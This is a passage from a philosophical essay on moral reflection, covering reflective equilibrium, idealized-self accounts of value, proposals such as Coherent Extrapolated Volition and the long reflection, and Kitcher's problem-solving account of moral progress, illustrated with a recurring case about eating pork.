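Copp also mentioned that charisma and pressure to conform make people's judgments drift. Knight replies that the more such forces affect a judgment, the less reflective it is. This answers the case of Daniel and his threats, but not the two equilibria in the worked example, where nobody pressured Ruth and the outcome depended on whether the butcher spoke to her first. Experiments have found that the order of cases affects even professional philosophers' judgments, so the worry also applies outside invented examples.

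Some of this looseness is avoidable. Jack Woods points out that many versions of the method let a person reach equilibrium just by coming to believe that her principles and judgments agree, even if they don't. Kauppinen and Hirvelä prefer a version on which the views must actually support each other. On this version, Ruth can't reach equilibrium just by believing she has, though both of her equilibria still qualify.

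Copp's objection therefore fails when people change their views for a reason, but it holds when their views depend on something they would themselves call irrelevant, such as who spoke first. Once Ruth notices this, she can compare the two packages directly. If she still can't choose, she can hold her conclusion about pork less firmly, though Haslett would say, rightly, that her choice is still arbitrary.

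### Evolution and prejudice

Peter Singer distrusts people's intuitive moral judgments because of where they come from. In 1974, he suggested that all our intuitive judgments about particular cases probably derive from discarded religions, warped views about sex and the body, or customs that once helped a group to survive. In 2005, he added an argument from evolution that uses two well-known cases. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one. But most reject pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this would also kill one person and save five.

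In a 2001 brain-imaging study, Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered close-up cases like the footbridge. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors faced situations like the footbridge for a very long time, while people have been able to kill by diverting a trolley only for the past century or two. He thinks that how long a way of killing has been possible does not matter morally, so our different reactions should not guide our theories.

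Folke Tersman replies that Singer is using the method he attacks. Singer starts from a moral judgment he is sure of, that it doesn't matter how long a way of killing has existed. He combines this judgment with a theory from psychology to reject a judgment he trusts less, which is what someone seeking wide reflective equilibrium is supposed to do. Anyone Singer convinces can exclude the suspect judgments at the start, or include them and revise them after considering the psychology.

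David Enoch adds that evolution may sometimes have pushed people towards the truth. It probably made them think that pain is bad and survival is good, and both beliefs are very plausible. A critic who says that evolution distorted a judgment needs some view about what matters, which is itself a moral judgment. So Singer's argument can discredit some intuitions, but not all of them at once without undermining itself.

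Tersman's reply helps only people who know what has influenced them. Kauppinen and Hirvelä admit that many versions of the method let people keep relying on a judgment shaped by disgust if they don't realize that disgust has shaped it. Ruth may have the same difficulty with bacon, since Piazza and Loughnan's findings suggest that people are poor judges of this influence.

Knight wants people to seek out corrective experiences and also to study views from other societies. He accepts that some prejudice will survive even this, but says every other method in ethics has the same limit. This is a fair defence of choosing reflective equilibrium over its rivals, but it doesn't make the surviving prejudices more credible.

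### Whether the method says anything

Tersman's reply to Singer has annoyed critics more than it has persuaded them. Whenever someone finds a fault in people's judgments, defenders of wide reflective equilibrium agree and add the fault to the list of things to consider. Singer called a method this accommodating "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz thought that following it meant only being informed and consistent, and then returning to the usual philosophical arguments. Tristram McPherson has similarly complained that reflective equilibrium absorbs disputes about method without settling them.

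Scanlon, as we saw, accepts most of this but says that the method still rules out two shortcuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him because it lists philosophers who take them. Brandt, R. M. Hare, Elizabeth Anderson and de Maagt all describe ways to justify moral views before reflective equilibrium or without it. Samuel Freeman adds that the method excludes moral scepticism and attempts to derive moral principles purely from facts or from the meanings of words. Since the method conflicts with so many views, it must have some content.

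But Raz also complained that the method doesn't guide anyone's choice of moral views, and a list of excluded positions doesn't help much with that choice. Ruth already knows that she shouldn't deduce her ethics from a definition of "good". She wants to know whether to give up her view of pork or the principle about suffering. Knight gives Raz the same answer he gave Haslett, that nobody can make this choice without using their own judgment.

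This is true, but a method can still offer guidance. The formal model of Beisbart and colleagues starts from a person's own judgments and, once they have set its weights, determines which revision they should make. Raz's objection holds against the informal versions that most philosophers use, but against the formal model it leaves only the open question of what the weights should be.

### A solitary method

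In Rawls's early account, only the opinions of the author and the reader count. Annette Baier was not satisfied with seeking a theory that fitted all her own considered judgments if other people would need a different one. Anderson objects that moral views must move other people to have any effect on the world, and a philosopher can reach equilibrium at a desk without moving anybody. She favours a pragmatist approach, in which people test moral views partly by living with the results.

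Whether this is an objection depends on what the method is for. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that Galileo was justified in believing that there are mountains on the moon, although he couldn't convince his colleague Cremonini, who refused to look through the telescope. A cult leader may convince all his followers without being justified in what he believes. Being justified in holding a belief is therefore different from justifying it to someone else. But on a question like how a country should treat its farm animals, we might reasonably want both.

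Defenders who want both have developed forms of *public* reflective equilibrium, which bring other people's views into the process. In one form, each person seeks equilibrium from within their own religion or philosophy, and they converge on shared political principles for different reasons. The later Rawls called this convergence an overlapping consensus. He used the term "full reflective equilibrium" for the case where everyone's equilibrium is wide and everyone affirms the same conception of justice.

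Other philosophers ask people for their views. Julian Savulescu and colleagues use survey data. For their book on disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. De-Shalit has since recommended walking around different parts of a city and starting conversations. Alice Baderin worries that this approach requires too much of the public, since many people have no general moral principles, and those who do may hold conflicting ones.

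Baderin therefore proposes that philosophers use the public's judgments about particular cases but do the theorizing themselves. Philosophers' own judgments about cases are hard to separate from the theories they already hold, while the public's judgments give them something independent to test a theory against. Philosophers may reject some public judgments, but if they never change a theory in response to any, they aren't seriously seeking equilibrium. A weakness of the proposal is that philosophers can adjust their theories but not the judgments, which belong to other people.

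Public methods answer Anderson's complaint about isolation fairly well, but they do less to correct mistakes that most people share. A philosopher who took British judgments about farming as evidence would also take in the bias towards eating pigs described earlier, and the interviews would leave out the animals affected by that bias.

### Three replacements

Brandt wanted a test that didn't rely on moral convictions, so he began with desires. In what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, presented as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt counted the desire as rational if it survived. Morality enters at a second stage, which asks what moral system people would want for their society if they were fully rational and expected to spend their whole lives in it. Brandt compares this approach with Rawls's in *The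 science of man and wide reflective equilibrium* (1990). He thought such people would choose a form of utilitarianism, which judges things by how much they add to overall well-being.

For Ruth, the therapy would mean visiting the pig farm many times, perhaps just before breakfast, with a good grasp of what the sows feel. If she stopped wanting bacon, that would show her desire for it had depended on not having the facts clearly in mind. Brandt explains, as reflective equilibrium does not, why she might need to meet the same fact several times before it affects her. He can also prefer the farm visit to Daniel's film simply because the film misled her.

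But Ruth might still want bacon after the therapy, and then Brandt can only say that her desire is rational. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* raises this objection to his utilitarian conclusion, arguing that people would choose the utilitarian society mainly because they were already benevolent, whether or not they had been through the therapy. Someone who cared only for himself could consider all the facts and choose differently. Knight, drawing on Norman Daniels, adds that the patient's desires come from a society that already has a moral code. The inherited moral opinions Brandt hoped to avoid therefore still influence his method through what people have learned to want.

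Ben Eggleston's proposal in *Practical Equilibrium* (2010) is closer to Rawls's. It keeps the idea that a moral theory must harmonize with a person's intuitions, but it recognizes two kinds of harmony. Reflective equilibrium counts only the first, in which the theory *entails* the intuition, meaning that the intuition is true if the theory is. In the second, the theory *approves* of the intuition, meaning that according to the theory it is good for the person to have that intuition.

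Eggleston's main example is the intuition that punishing an innocent person is never justified. Utilitarianism conflicts with this intuition, because in some rare case such a punishment might do the most good. In reflective equilibrium, that conflict counts against utilitarianism. But if people thought that punishing the innocent was sometimes right, everyone would have to fear being the next victim, and officials would often misjudge when it was worth doing. A utilitarian can therefore say that the intuition is false but that people should keep it. Eggleston thinks this is also a way for the theory to be responsive to intuition.

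He reasons that people implicitly claim both that their moral intuitions are true and that it is good to have them. In George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*, Maggie Tulliver keeps only the second claim. She admits to her brother that she has often done wrong, but says he would be better for having the feelings that led her to it. A theory that implied these feelings were good to have would have something in its favour, even though it also implied that her actions were wrong.

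Utilitarians have the most to gain from this, but Eggleston argues that others could use it too. Suppose the true moral rules are so intricate that people would keep making mistakes in following them. A theory made up of those rules could also require people to cultivate simpler intuitions, so that they do less wrong overall. Eggleston concedes that Kant's theory can't do this, because it would forbid people to encourage false beliefs in themselves.

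Bernard Williams objected to an earlier two-level theory of this kind. He argued that people who reflect on an intuition they believe to be false tend to lose either the intuition or the belief that it is false. Eggleston accepts that this may happen. If it doesn't, he thinks the person can live with the inconsistency and still make decisions.

Ruth would save her own dog from a fire before a stranger's pig, though the principle about suffering gives her no reason to. Practical equilibrium would help her keep this attachment, which she may not want to lose. A theory could count the attachment as good to have because people who love particular animals look after them better. It would be harder to find a plausible theory on which being untroubled by eating pork is good. The proposal is useful for thinking about character, but it worsens the earlier problem of several equilibria, because every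 theory that passes Rawls's test of fit also passes Eggleston's, as do some that fail Rawls's. It also doesn't help with Brandt's worry, because showing that a belief is good to have doesn't make it more credible.

The philosopher Paul Thagard compares practices with their goals instead of comparing principles with intuitions. A person picks an area of life, lists its practices and the norms people might adopt for them, and works out what goals the practices ought to serve. She then finds out how well each practice achieves those goals and adopts the norms of the practices that do best.

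This procedure works well where people agree about the goals. Doctors who want patients to live longer can compare treatments without consulting their intuitions about surgery. In Ruth's case, the procedure would direct her to evidence that she could otherwise ignore, such as how often sows are injured in different housing and what each system costs. It could also give her reason to revise her views even if they are in equilibrium, because the farms she supports may still do badly by goals she accepts.

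The result of Thagard's procedure then depends on the goals. The crowded farm may be the better choice if the only goal of pig farming is cheap meat, but probably not if the goals include sparing animals severe suffering. Ruth and her butcher disagree about what the goals should be, and it is hard to see how she could settle that except by weighing proposed goals against her considered judgments. The procedure therefore works better as part of wide reflective equilibrium than as a replacement for it.

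### Justification and improvement

The cases of Anna and the butcher both count against the claim that a person is justified in holding a moral view because it is in reflective equilibrium. That claim is hard to defend. Scanlon, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä, offer the most successful defences of reflective equilibrium, but they abandon this claim and look for justification partly in the quality of the starting points or of the decisions along the way.

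Someone might instead want reflection to improve their values, and the objections then have different force. Anna's case matters less, because a method can improve most people's values even if it fails for someone whose convictions are all monstrous. Copp's drifting standard is no longer a fault in itself, since nobody's values can improve without changing. Hidden bias matters more, because if Ruth's taste for bacon decides which judgment she gives up each time two conflict, her views will become steadily more consistent without becoming any better.

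Reflection could even make her moral views worse. If she settles on the principles about companion animals, she has to accept bullfighting to make her views consistent. If tormenting bulls for entertainment is wrong, she would then have given up a correct view.

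## Judging values by what an idealized self would endorse

If reflection can make Ruth's values worse, she needs a standard for judging it. One candidate is what she would value if she knew more and reasoned better. On this view, reflection is good when it brings a person's values closer to those of their idealized self.

Realists and subjectivists can both consult this idealized self, for different reasons. A realist treats the idealized Ruth as more likely than the actual Ruth to see the moral facts about pork. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a different position, *idealizing subjectivism*, on which something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, the person would favour it after a suitable process of idealization. The word "because" separates the two positions. For the idealizing subjectivist, the idealized Ruth's attitudes make pork wrong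 for Ruth, and there is no further fact that she could have missed.

### Error without independent moral facts

Unlike a strict subjectivist, an idealizing subjectivist can say that Ruth was wrong about pork last year, because she would have objected if she had understood what she was buying.

Carlsmith gives several examples of this kind of error. A man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. A woman is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realized she only wanted to impress a friend. Another man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. All three are mistaken by a standard that comes from their own minds, so a subjectivist can explain their errors without appealing to moral facts outside those minds.

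A drawback of this view is that some terrible values may involve no error. Norcross's Fred knows what he does to his puppies. If he would still want their brains after learning everything and thinking it through, he makes no mistake by his own standard. Carlsmith accepts that the view has consequences like this. Other people could still condemn Fred and stop him, but they couldn't truthfully tell him he had overlooked a reason of his own.

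David Enoch asked in 2005 why a subjectivist should idealize at all. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) reports his analogy with a watch. We check a watch's batteries because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would not have that reason. Enoch thinks that improving a person's desires likewise makes sense only if there is something independent for them to get right.

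Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, namely what an option would really be like, and that this isn't a moral fact. Someone carefully testing which ice cream a person likes best will have them cleanse their palate between flavours, without assuming that any flavour is the correct favourite. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. If Ruth wants pork because she imagines contented pigs in a field, she doesn't quite want the pork in the shop.

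This is a good answer to Enoch. Sobel defends it for theories of a person's own well-being and thinks it extends to reasons for action. But it only supports giving Ruth an accurate picture, and most descriptions of an idealized self also make the person calmer, kinder or more consistent, changes that need a separate defence.

### What counts as ideal

Suppose two versions of Ruth know all the facts about pig farming. One stood in the sheds until she could vividly imagine each sow's distress, and the other read the same facts in a quiet room. The first can't bear the thought of eating bacon, while the second thinks factory farming is regrettable but acceptable for the sake of cheap food.

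We can't decide which of them is the ideal Ruth without deciding whether strong feeling helped the first one appreciate the facts or clouded her judgment. More facts about pigs won't settle that, because it is partly a question about what should matter to Ruth. The idealized self was supposed to answer that question, and Carlsmith worries that this makes the account circular.

Ruth could choose whichever procedure she prefers now. But she may be torn between the two, and if her present preference determines which is right, that preference can't be mistaken. She could instead use the procedure she would choose if she were idealized, but then she first needs to know how to idealize herself. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system.

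It also isn't enough that a procedure leaves a person approving of it. If Daniel kept Ruth at a campaign camp for a year, she might come out grateful to him.

Even full information, which looks like the least controversial part of the ideal, may change a person a great deal. Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold all the relevant facts, and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. He can't explain their appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would rather have a world of happy puppies. The galactic Carlsmith may have found something precious, or he may have become a stranger whose preferences don't matter to the person he came from. If there are no independent moral facts, it is hard to say what would make one description correct rather than the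 other.

### Too many ideal selves

Idealization may produce several selves who disagree, even if we agree on what it involves. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, gives the example of Greenie, who wants health, good relationships, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information and coherent desires, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a green-technology investor or an eco-terrorist. The biologist and the terrorist both develop values that Greenie already has, and each might be horrified by the other.

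One could favour the ideal self most similar to the actual Greenie. Horne objects that we idealize because the actual self is ignorant and muddled, so similarity to it is a poor reason to favour an ideal self. Several ideal selves may also be equally similar to the actual Greenie.

Horne considers letting the ideal selves vote, for instance by ranking the options and adding up points, and expects that some voting rule would produce a winner. But Greenie could hardly carry out the calculation. Even if someone told her the result, she might not feel motivated to act on it, since the selves who backed it could have had conflicting reasons. Subjectivists usually want a closer link between what a person has reason to do and what could move that person to act.

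Horne prefers to let the actual Greenie survey her ideal selves and appoint one as a trustee to decide what she should do. This leaves the final choice to the person whose judgment needed correcting. Horne replies that idealization has already removed ignorance and incoherence from every ideal self, so the remaining choice can be hers. The reply is reasonable, but Horne admits that the proposal solves the problem only if there is one self Greenie would choose. If her choice would depend on which ideal self she met first, there would still be no single answer.

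Ruth is in a similar position. One ideal self might develop her concern about suffering, and another might develop her sense that people owe most to the creatures they live with. Their views resemble the two equilibria she could reach by Rawls's method, and neither view has to rest on a factual mistake.

### Waiting for a verdict

Carlsmith's third problem is passivity. Suppose Ruth decides to do whatever she would choose with full information, and then she gets full information. When she asks whether to buy pork, the answer is whatever she would choose with full information, but she now has it and hasn't chosen. If she keeps trying to predict her choice, she will never make one.

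Carlsmith notes that some versions of the view avoid this loop by relying on desires, which can arise without anyone deciding to have them. Ruth might find that she no longer wants bacon. But if she still wants it and also wants to spare the pigs, she may have to decide which desire to act on.

A related problem is that more checking is always possible. If ten copies of Ruth have thought about pork for a thousand years, she can ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies for a million years, with another group to check their reasoning. A realist can say the checking should stop when she reaches the truth. But for a subjectivist, the process is supposed to determine the answer, so an arbitrary stopping point makes the answer arbitrary too.

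Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing them. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that idealized self. If the friend would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it.

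This is liberating, but Carlsmith then has to explain how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. He is moderately optimistic that an explanation exists and says he hasn't worked it out.

### Setting up the reflection

These problems become more concrete when someone tries to describe the reflection in detail, as Lukas Gloor does in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He divides a reflection procedure into an *environment*, which is the set of options a person has while reflecting, and a *strategy*, which is how the person uses them.

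In Gloor's favourite environment, Ruth would live somewhere comfortable, such as a house by a lake, while the outside world stood still. A superintelligent AI adviser would answer her questions and try not to push its own values. She could talk to simulated philosophers and run experiments in virtual reality on copies of herself. One copy might grow up on a pig farm, and another might meet the butcher before hearing Norcross's argument. At the end, Ruth would write down her values as precisely as she could.

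She could choose a more conservative strategy and treat some convictions as fixed from the start. For example, she might keep the principle about suffering and use her time to work out what it implies for fish and insects. Or she could be more open-minded and learn as much as possible before committing herself to anything, including a method of moral reasoning.

Gloor thinks that either extreme would be a mistake for most people. Ruth would learn nothing if she were completely conservative, and she would never finish if she were completely open-minded, because finishing requires forming convictions at some point. If there were independent moral facts, the right time to form convictions would be when she knew enough to recognize those facts. Gloor doubts that such facts exist, and without them he sees no single correct time.

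Ruth could guard against some dangers, at least in principle, with time limits, trusted companions and independent checks. She might try a simulated pleasure so intense that she forgot about the pigs. She might meet an argument that persuades people by exploiting a quirk of the human mind, as a better-made version of Daniel's film could. Somebody might simulate her whole reflection to find out how to steer it. The adviser might mistakenly think it knew her values better than she did.

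Gloor also lists judgment calls that Ruth can't avoid. If she reflects alone, loneliness may affect her conclusions, and if she brings friends, she may absorb their values. She has to choose whether to read Norcross before or after she talks to the butcher. She has to decide whether to enhance her intelligence, and whether she would trust the person she would become. Because the outside world is stopped, no pigs are suffering while she thinks, so she may lose the urgency that makes people devote their lives to a cause.

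Because there may be no neutral way to make these decisions, some path dependence may remain even if Ruth avoids every trap. If slightly different arrangements would lead her to confident but very different values, then in Gloor's terms her idealized values are *under-defined*. This needn't trouble her if every version of her condemns factory farming and they disagree only about insects, because she still knows what to do about pork. It matters more if she has been putting off a decision about pork because she expects reflection to give her a unique answer.

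Gloor asks why someone competent to design such a procedure shouldn't also be competent to form some moral convictions now. Ruth, for example, has more experience of dogs and pigs than of experiments on simulated copies of herself. This is a strong argument against deferring all her moral judgements, but a weaker defence of her current ones, because eating pork also gave her a taste for it, which could bias her.

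### Idealizing a whole society

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He wanted a goal for a very powerful AI that didn't depend on its programmers' moral opinions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. It would then act on the wishes that converged. In his later post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says the aim is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". Programmers would still have to decide what counts as maturing together and how much agreement counts as convergence. If Ruth's and the butcher's extrapolated wishes about farming stayed opposed, there would be no shared wish for the AI to act on. Pigs would count only as far as the extrapolated people cared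 about them.

The *long reflection*, which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice*, leaves the thinking to actual people. Humanity would first protect itself from catastrophe and then take its time deciding what future it wants. In a discussion below Wei Dai (2026), *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explains that he meant this to happen before anyone builds superintelligent AI. People would delay radical and irreversible steps, such as spreading through the galaxy, but they wouldn't ban all new technology. Ideally, he would allow thousands of years. He doesn't want a formal structure, because philosophy, politics and religion have already produced great moral progress without one, and a formal process might get stuck.

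Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, thinks "reflection" wrongly suggests that people mainly need more time to think. In Wei Dai's view, people are also bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, easy to manipulate and preoccupied with status. Fixing these flaws would take a long *self-correction*, which might fail. Ord agrees with much of this and regards reflection and self-correction as parts of the same project, but would secure humanity's survival before starting it. Wei Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because it might go badly wrong early on or stop reflecting too soon out of overconfidence. This worry is reasonable, since careless people could also be careless in deciding when they have thought enough.

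### Reflection as a proxy

A commenter on Wei Dai's post objects that even a reflection process people endorse is only a proxy for their values, a stand-in that usually gives similar answers. The objection relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it. A teenager may be sure they want to be a doctor, train for ten years, and hate the job within a month. The commenter imagines people making the same mistake on a cosmic scale. They decide they value happiness, fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much of it as possible, and leave nobody who could notice that this wasn't what they wanted.

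Strong optimization makes this worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose Ruth's idealized self scores different ways of feeding the world. Ending crowded farms is worth 5, and she scores it accurately because she understands it. She also scores 1,000 strange schemes that are worth nothing, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. Any one scheme has only about a 5% chance of scoring above 5. But if she searches all 1,000 for the highest score, the worthless scheme she finds will almost certainly beat the farm reform. Its score will be about 9.7 on average.

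The calculation assumes that each scheme has a true worth apart from its score, which an idealizing subjectivist may deny. The commenter compares reflection to finding the prime factors of a very large number, where even the best available procedure might miss one. Another participant replies that the number has the same factors whatever procedure we use, but that this kind of subjectivist defines the goal as whatever the right procedure produces, so that procedure can't miss it.

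The reply succeeds against the claim that a perfect procedure could fail in this way. It doesn't protect any procedure people could actually run, because that would only be a proxy for the perfect one. Ruth's lakeside house might have a badly designed adviser, or she might stop a century too early. Subjectivists therefore have their own reasons not to rely entirely on the result.

The commenter recommends not optimizing too hard for any set of values, and starting with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty or developing substitutes that taste as good as meat. A stricter safeguard would reject any future values that people today would hate. But the commenter admits that earlier societies could have used the same safeguard to make wives' obedience permanent.

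### One endpoint or many

The objection from many ideal selves would be much weaker if careful reflection always led to the same place. There is some reason to expect convergence. Many moral views rest on false beliefs or recommend policies that fail, so facts rule them out. Moral views are also connected, so changing one gives people reason to revise others. Someone who accepts that pigs suffer as dogs do will find it hard to keep all their other views about farming. Ord thinks that if people avoid the traps and take long enough, "we should get there".

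But facts and consistency may not be enough to produce agreement. Suppose one person thinks that no amount of joy can make up for severe suffering, and concludes that an empty universe would be best. Another thinks that the joys of a flourishing world can outweigh its pains. Both could know every fact about suffering and joy, hold consistent views and approve of staying as they are. To show that reflection can end in only one of these views, we would need an argument that would persuade every well-informed mind, whatever it starts out caring about, and nobody has a convincing example of one.

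Gloor compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter can both be fit without either misunderstanding what fitness is. He thinks "doing good impartially" also has several defensible interpretations. A realist will reply that morality isn't like choosing a sport, because a marathon runner's training doesn't affect the sprinter, while a butcher's view of eating pork affects pigs. That is a reason to care about the disagreement, but not evidence that further reflection would end it.

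The case for many endpoints of reflection is stronger for complete moral outlooks than for particular practices, because outlooks that differ about an empty universe can still agree that Fred should not harm his puppies.

Someone who thinks moral reflection probably has many endpoints might keep reflecting in case there is only one. Gloor thinks this makes sense for people who have no firm moral convictions to lose. If Ruth has already built her life around reducing suffering, she would give up something she cares about by becoming completely open-minded again, and a small chance of a single moral truth is only a small reason to do that.

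### Advice without final authority

Defenders can give up the claim that an idealized self determines what is valuable and still use one as an adviser. Carlsmith does this when he imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. When he imagines it becoming a civilization of ghosts with thoughts he can't follow, he begins to trust it less.

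A person's possible idealized selves can give useful advice even if they disagree on some questions. Carlsmith thinks few of his would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake for him. Ruth can likewise treat agreement among her plausible idealized selves as strong advice, though she still has to decide the questions on which they disagree.

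She can also ask what a version of herself that is easy to imagine would think, such as one who has visited both an ordinary farm and the one in Daniel's film, and has gone a month without bacon. She has good reason to trust that person's judgment about pork over her own, and could look next into whatever that person would want to investigate.

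## Moral change judged step by step, without a fixed endpoint

A doctor can tell that a patient is recovering without a theory of perfect health. On the trajectory view, people can often judge moral change without knowing where it would end. Ruth can compare what she thinks about pork now with what she thought last year, look at how she got from one view to the other, and ask whether the change corrected a mistake, even if she doesn't know what she would think after a thousand years of reflection by a lake.

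The view applies to communities as well as to individuals. Communities are easier to start with because their changes are slow and public and leave records.

### Progress from a problem

In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher measures progress as movement away from a present problem rather than towards a goal. He draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey and on the history of three changes: the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women, and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He thinks people in these cases found something wrong with how they lived and changed it, rather than discovering moral truths that had existed all along. Amanda Roth similarly argues in *Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving* (2012) that a change in values is progress if it resolves the difficulty that led people to question their old values.

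Kitcher also wants future progress to be less haphazard, and he proposes a method with eleven principles to achieve this. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes it as a method for moral practice, not theory. Kellogg (2022) lists all eleven principles in the review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*.

A situation becomes a candidate for inquiry when somebody resents the fact that accepted morality permits it. Since people resent many things, a community has to decide which complaints are urgent. For Kitcher, a complaint is urgent if representatives of the community's different perspectives would judge it so when well informed and initially somewhat sympathetic to the people complaining. The community then looks for a solution in what he calls an ideal conversation, where someone speaks for every group with a stake, nobody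 relies on claims that conflict with the best available information, and the participants engage with one another. A solution is justified if the participants in such a conversation would endorse the change from the old situation to the new one.

Some people have come to share the judgments that hold them back, so they don't complain. Kitcher therefore wants societies to review the limits they place on what members of some groups may aspire to be, even when nobody complains.

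### Votes for women

In 1872, Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis, and the registrar turned her away. She took her case to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1875 that she was a citizen but that citizenship didn't give her the vote. On Kitcher's account, her resentment was enough to make male-only voting a candidate for moral inquiry. The court's ruling was not the inquiry he has in mind, because the justices were settling a question of law and all nine were men.

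An ideal conversation would have included the suffragists and the men and women who opposed them. Some opponents thought women too delicate for politics. Others thought it unwise to risk a good arrangement. Both arguments depend partly on facts that the participants would have had to check. They could have looked at Wyoming, where women had voted since 1870 without any obvious disaster. Later, as Kellogg recounts, women entered the workforce in large numbers towards the end of the First World War, which made the claim that they were too delicate harder to believe.

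The participants would have had to check the suffragists' arguments too. Some supporters expected women to purify politics, but Jane Addams, the Chicago social reformer, told an audience in 1897 that she did not think women were better than men. She said women had not wrecked railroads or corrupted legislatures, but they had not had the chance to do so.

One of Kitcher's principles deals with arguments like the one about delicacy. If people give a claim about what a group is suited to as a reason not to listen sympathetically to its members, they have to open a second inquiry into that claim. Otherwise, opponents could have kept women out of the conversation by assuming what it was supposed to settle.

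The Nineteenth Amendment, which gave American women the vote, became law in August 1920. It counts as progress in Kitcher's sense only if people would keep the change through an indefinitely long series of further justified solutions. The century since is good evidence that they would, because hardly anyone who has lived with the change wants to reverse it. But nobody can check an endless series, so the verdict is provisional.

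Even after the amendment, Southern states kept most Black women from voting until the 1960s. On Kitcher's account, this was the next problem to solve, and it doesn't count against the change because he would compare 1920 with 1919 rather than with a perfect democracy.

Kellogg objects that nobody invited the suffragists to converse. One of the commentators in Kitcher's own book argues that much moral progress came about because the oppressed eventually seized some power. Kellogg thinks neither conversation nor seizing power explains how people come to give up settled preferences. He thinks a long conflict can lead them to do so by changing what they are arguing over. His example is Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients die. Kellogg thinks Kevorkian's 1999 homicide conviction moved the American debate about assisted dying beyond whether such deaths were suicide or murder.

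This is a good objection to conversation as an account of how moral change happens. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the change was an improvement, because people can win by marching what they would have won in a fair discussion. Bad causes also win by force, and Kitcher's imaginary conversation helps to distinguish them from good ones. But he wants people to use his method, and the suffragists' experience suggests that the powerful often join the conversation only after someone forces them to.

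### Whose problem counts

More basically, people can't say a change solved a problem without some view of what counts as a problem. American slaveholders in 1850 saw it as a problem that the people they enslaved kept escaping, and Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act that year to make escape harder. If solving any problem were progress, the Act would have been progress to the extent that it worked.

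Kitcher can exclude this case because the people escaping had the largest stake, and no conversation that represented them would have endorsed the Act. But to exclude it, he relies on the moral values that everyone's perspective counts and that people with complaints deserve sympathy. Dewey's approach also relies on moral values. He thought, roughly, that people make progress when they become more satisfied with how they live, after informed thought and with sympathy for others. This assumes that everyone's satisfaction matters.

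Calling progress a kind of learning doesn't avoid the difficulty. People who want to expel immigrants often say experience has taught them that immigration failed, while their opponents say these people have refused to learn. Neither side can win the argument just by describing how it reached its view, because the two sides disagree about which results were bad.

The objection is sound, but it defeats only a trajectory view that claims to need no values at all. A doctor needs some idea of what makes a patient healthier, but doesn't need a theory of perfect health. Similarly, people can believe that everyone affected by a practice deserves a hearing without knowing what an ideal society would be like.

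Pigs raise the same difficulty here as for constructivists, because they can't resent a moral code or take part in the conversation. Somebody could speak for them, but Ruth's butcher could follow all of Kitcher's rules while denying that pigs have a stake.

### Improving without a picture of perfection

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue against describing the ideal society first and measuring every change against it. They use a dilemma from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal is close to how people live now, they can judge it fairly well, but it probably contains their own blind spots. A farmer who imagined the ideal farm in 1950, for example, might have thought only of cleaner slaughterhouses. If the ideal is very different from the present, people know too little about it. They would have to know that all its attractive features could exist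 together, that it would suit the people living in it, that they could reach it by acceptable means, and that falling slightly short of it wouldn't be worse than what they have.

Buchanan and Powell prefer an account of moral progress whose standards are open to revision. They list types of progress, such as better compliance with valid moral norms and better moral motivation, but expect to correct the list. A moral realist can accept this openness because it concerns what people know. There may be a complete set of moral facts, but earlier generations made serious moral mistakes without noticing, so it would be surprising if the present generation had found all of those facts.

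Buchanan and Powell also care about how people achieve moral improvements. Britain ended slavery in its empire without a civil war, while the United States ended it only after a war that killed around 700,000 combatants. They suggest that if peaceful routes became common enough, people might reasonably stop counting a change as moral progress when achieving it did serious moral harm.

People have to judge moral progress from their current standpoint, so anything that distorts that standpoint can distort their judgment. Buchanan and Powell think inequality is one of the worst distortions. They retell a letter, found by Alexis de Tocqueville, that an aristocratic woman in France wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She writes as a loving grandmother, but mentions in passing that the authorities have punished her neighbours for a tax protest, breaking the leader on the wheel and hanging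 others. She approves, because it will teach people not to throw stones into their governors' gardens. Inequality can also seem to justify itself, since women who get no education have few chances to show what they could do with one.

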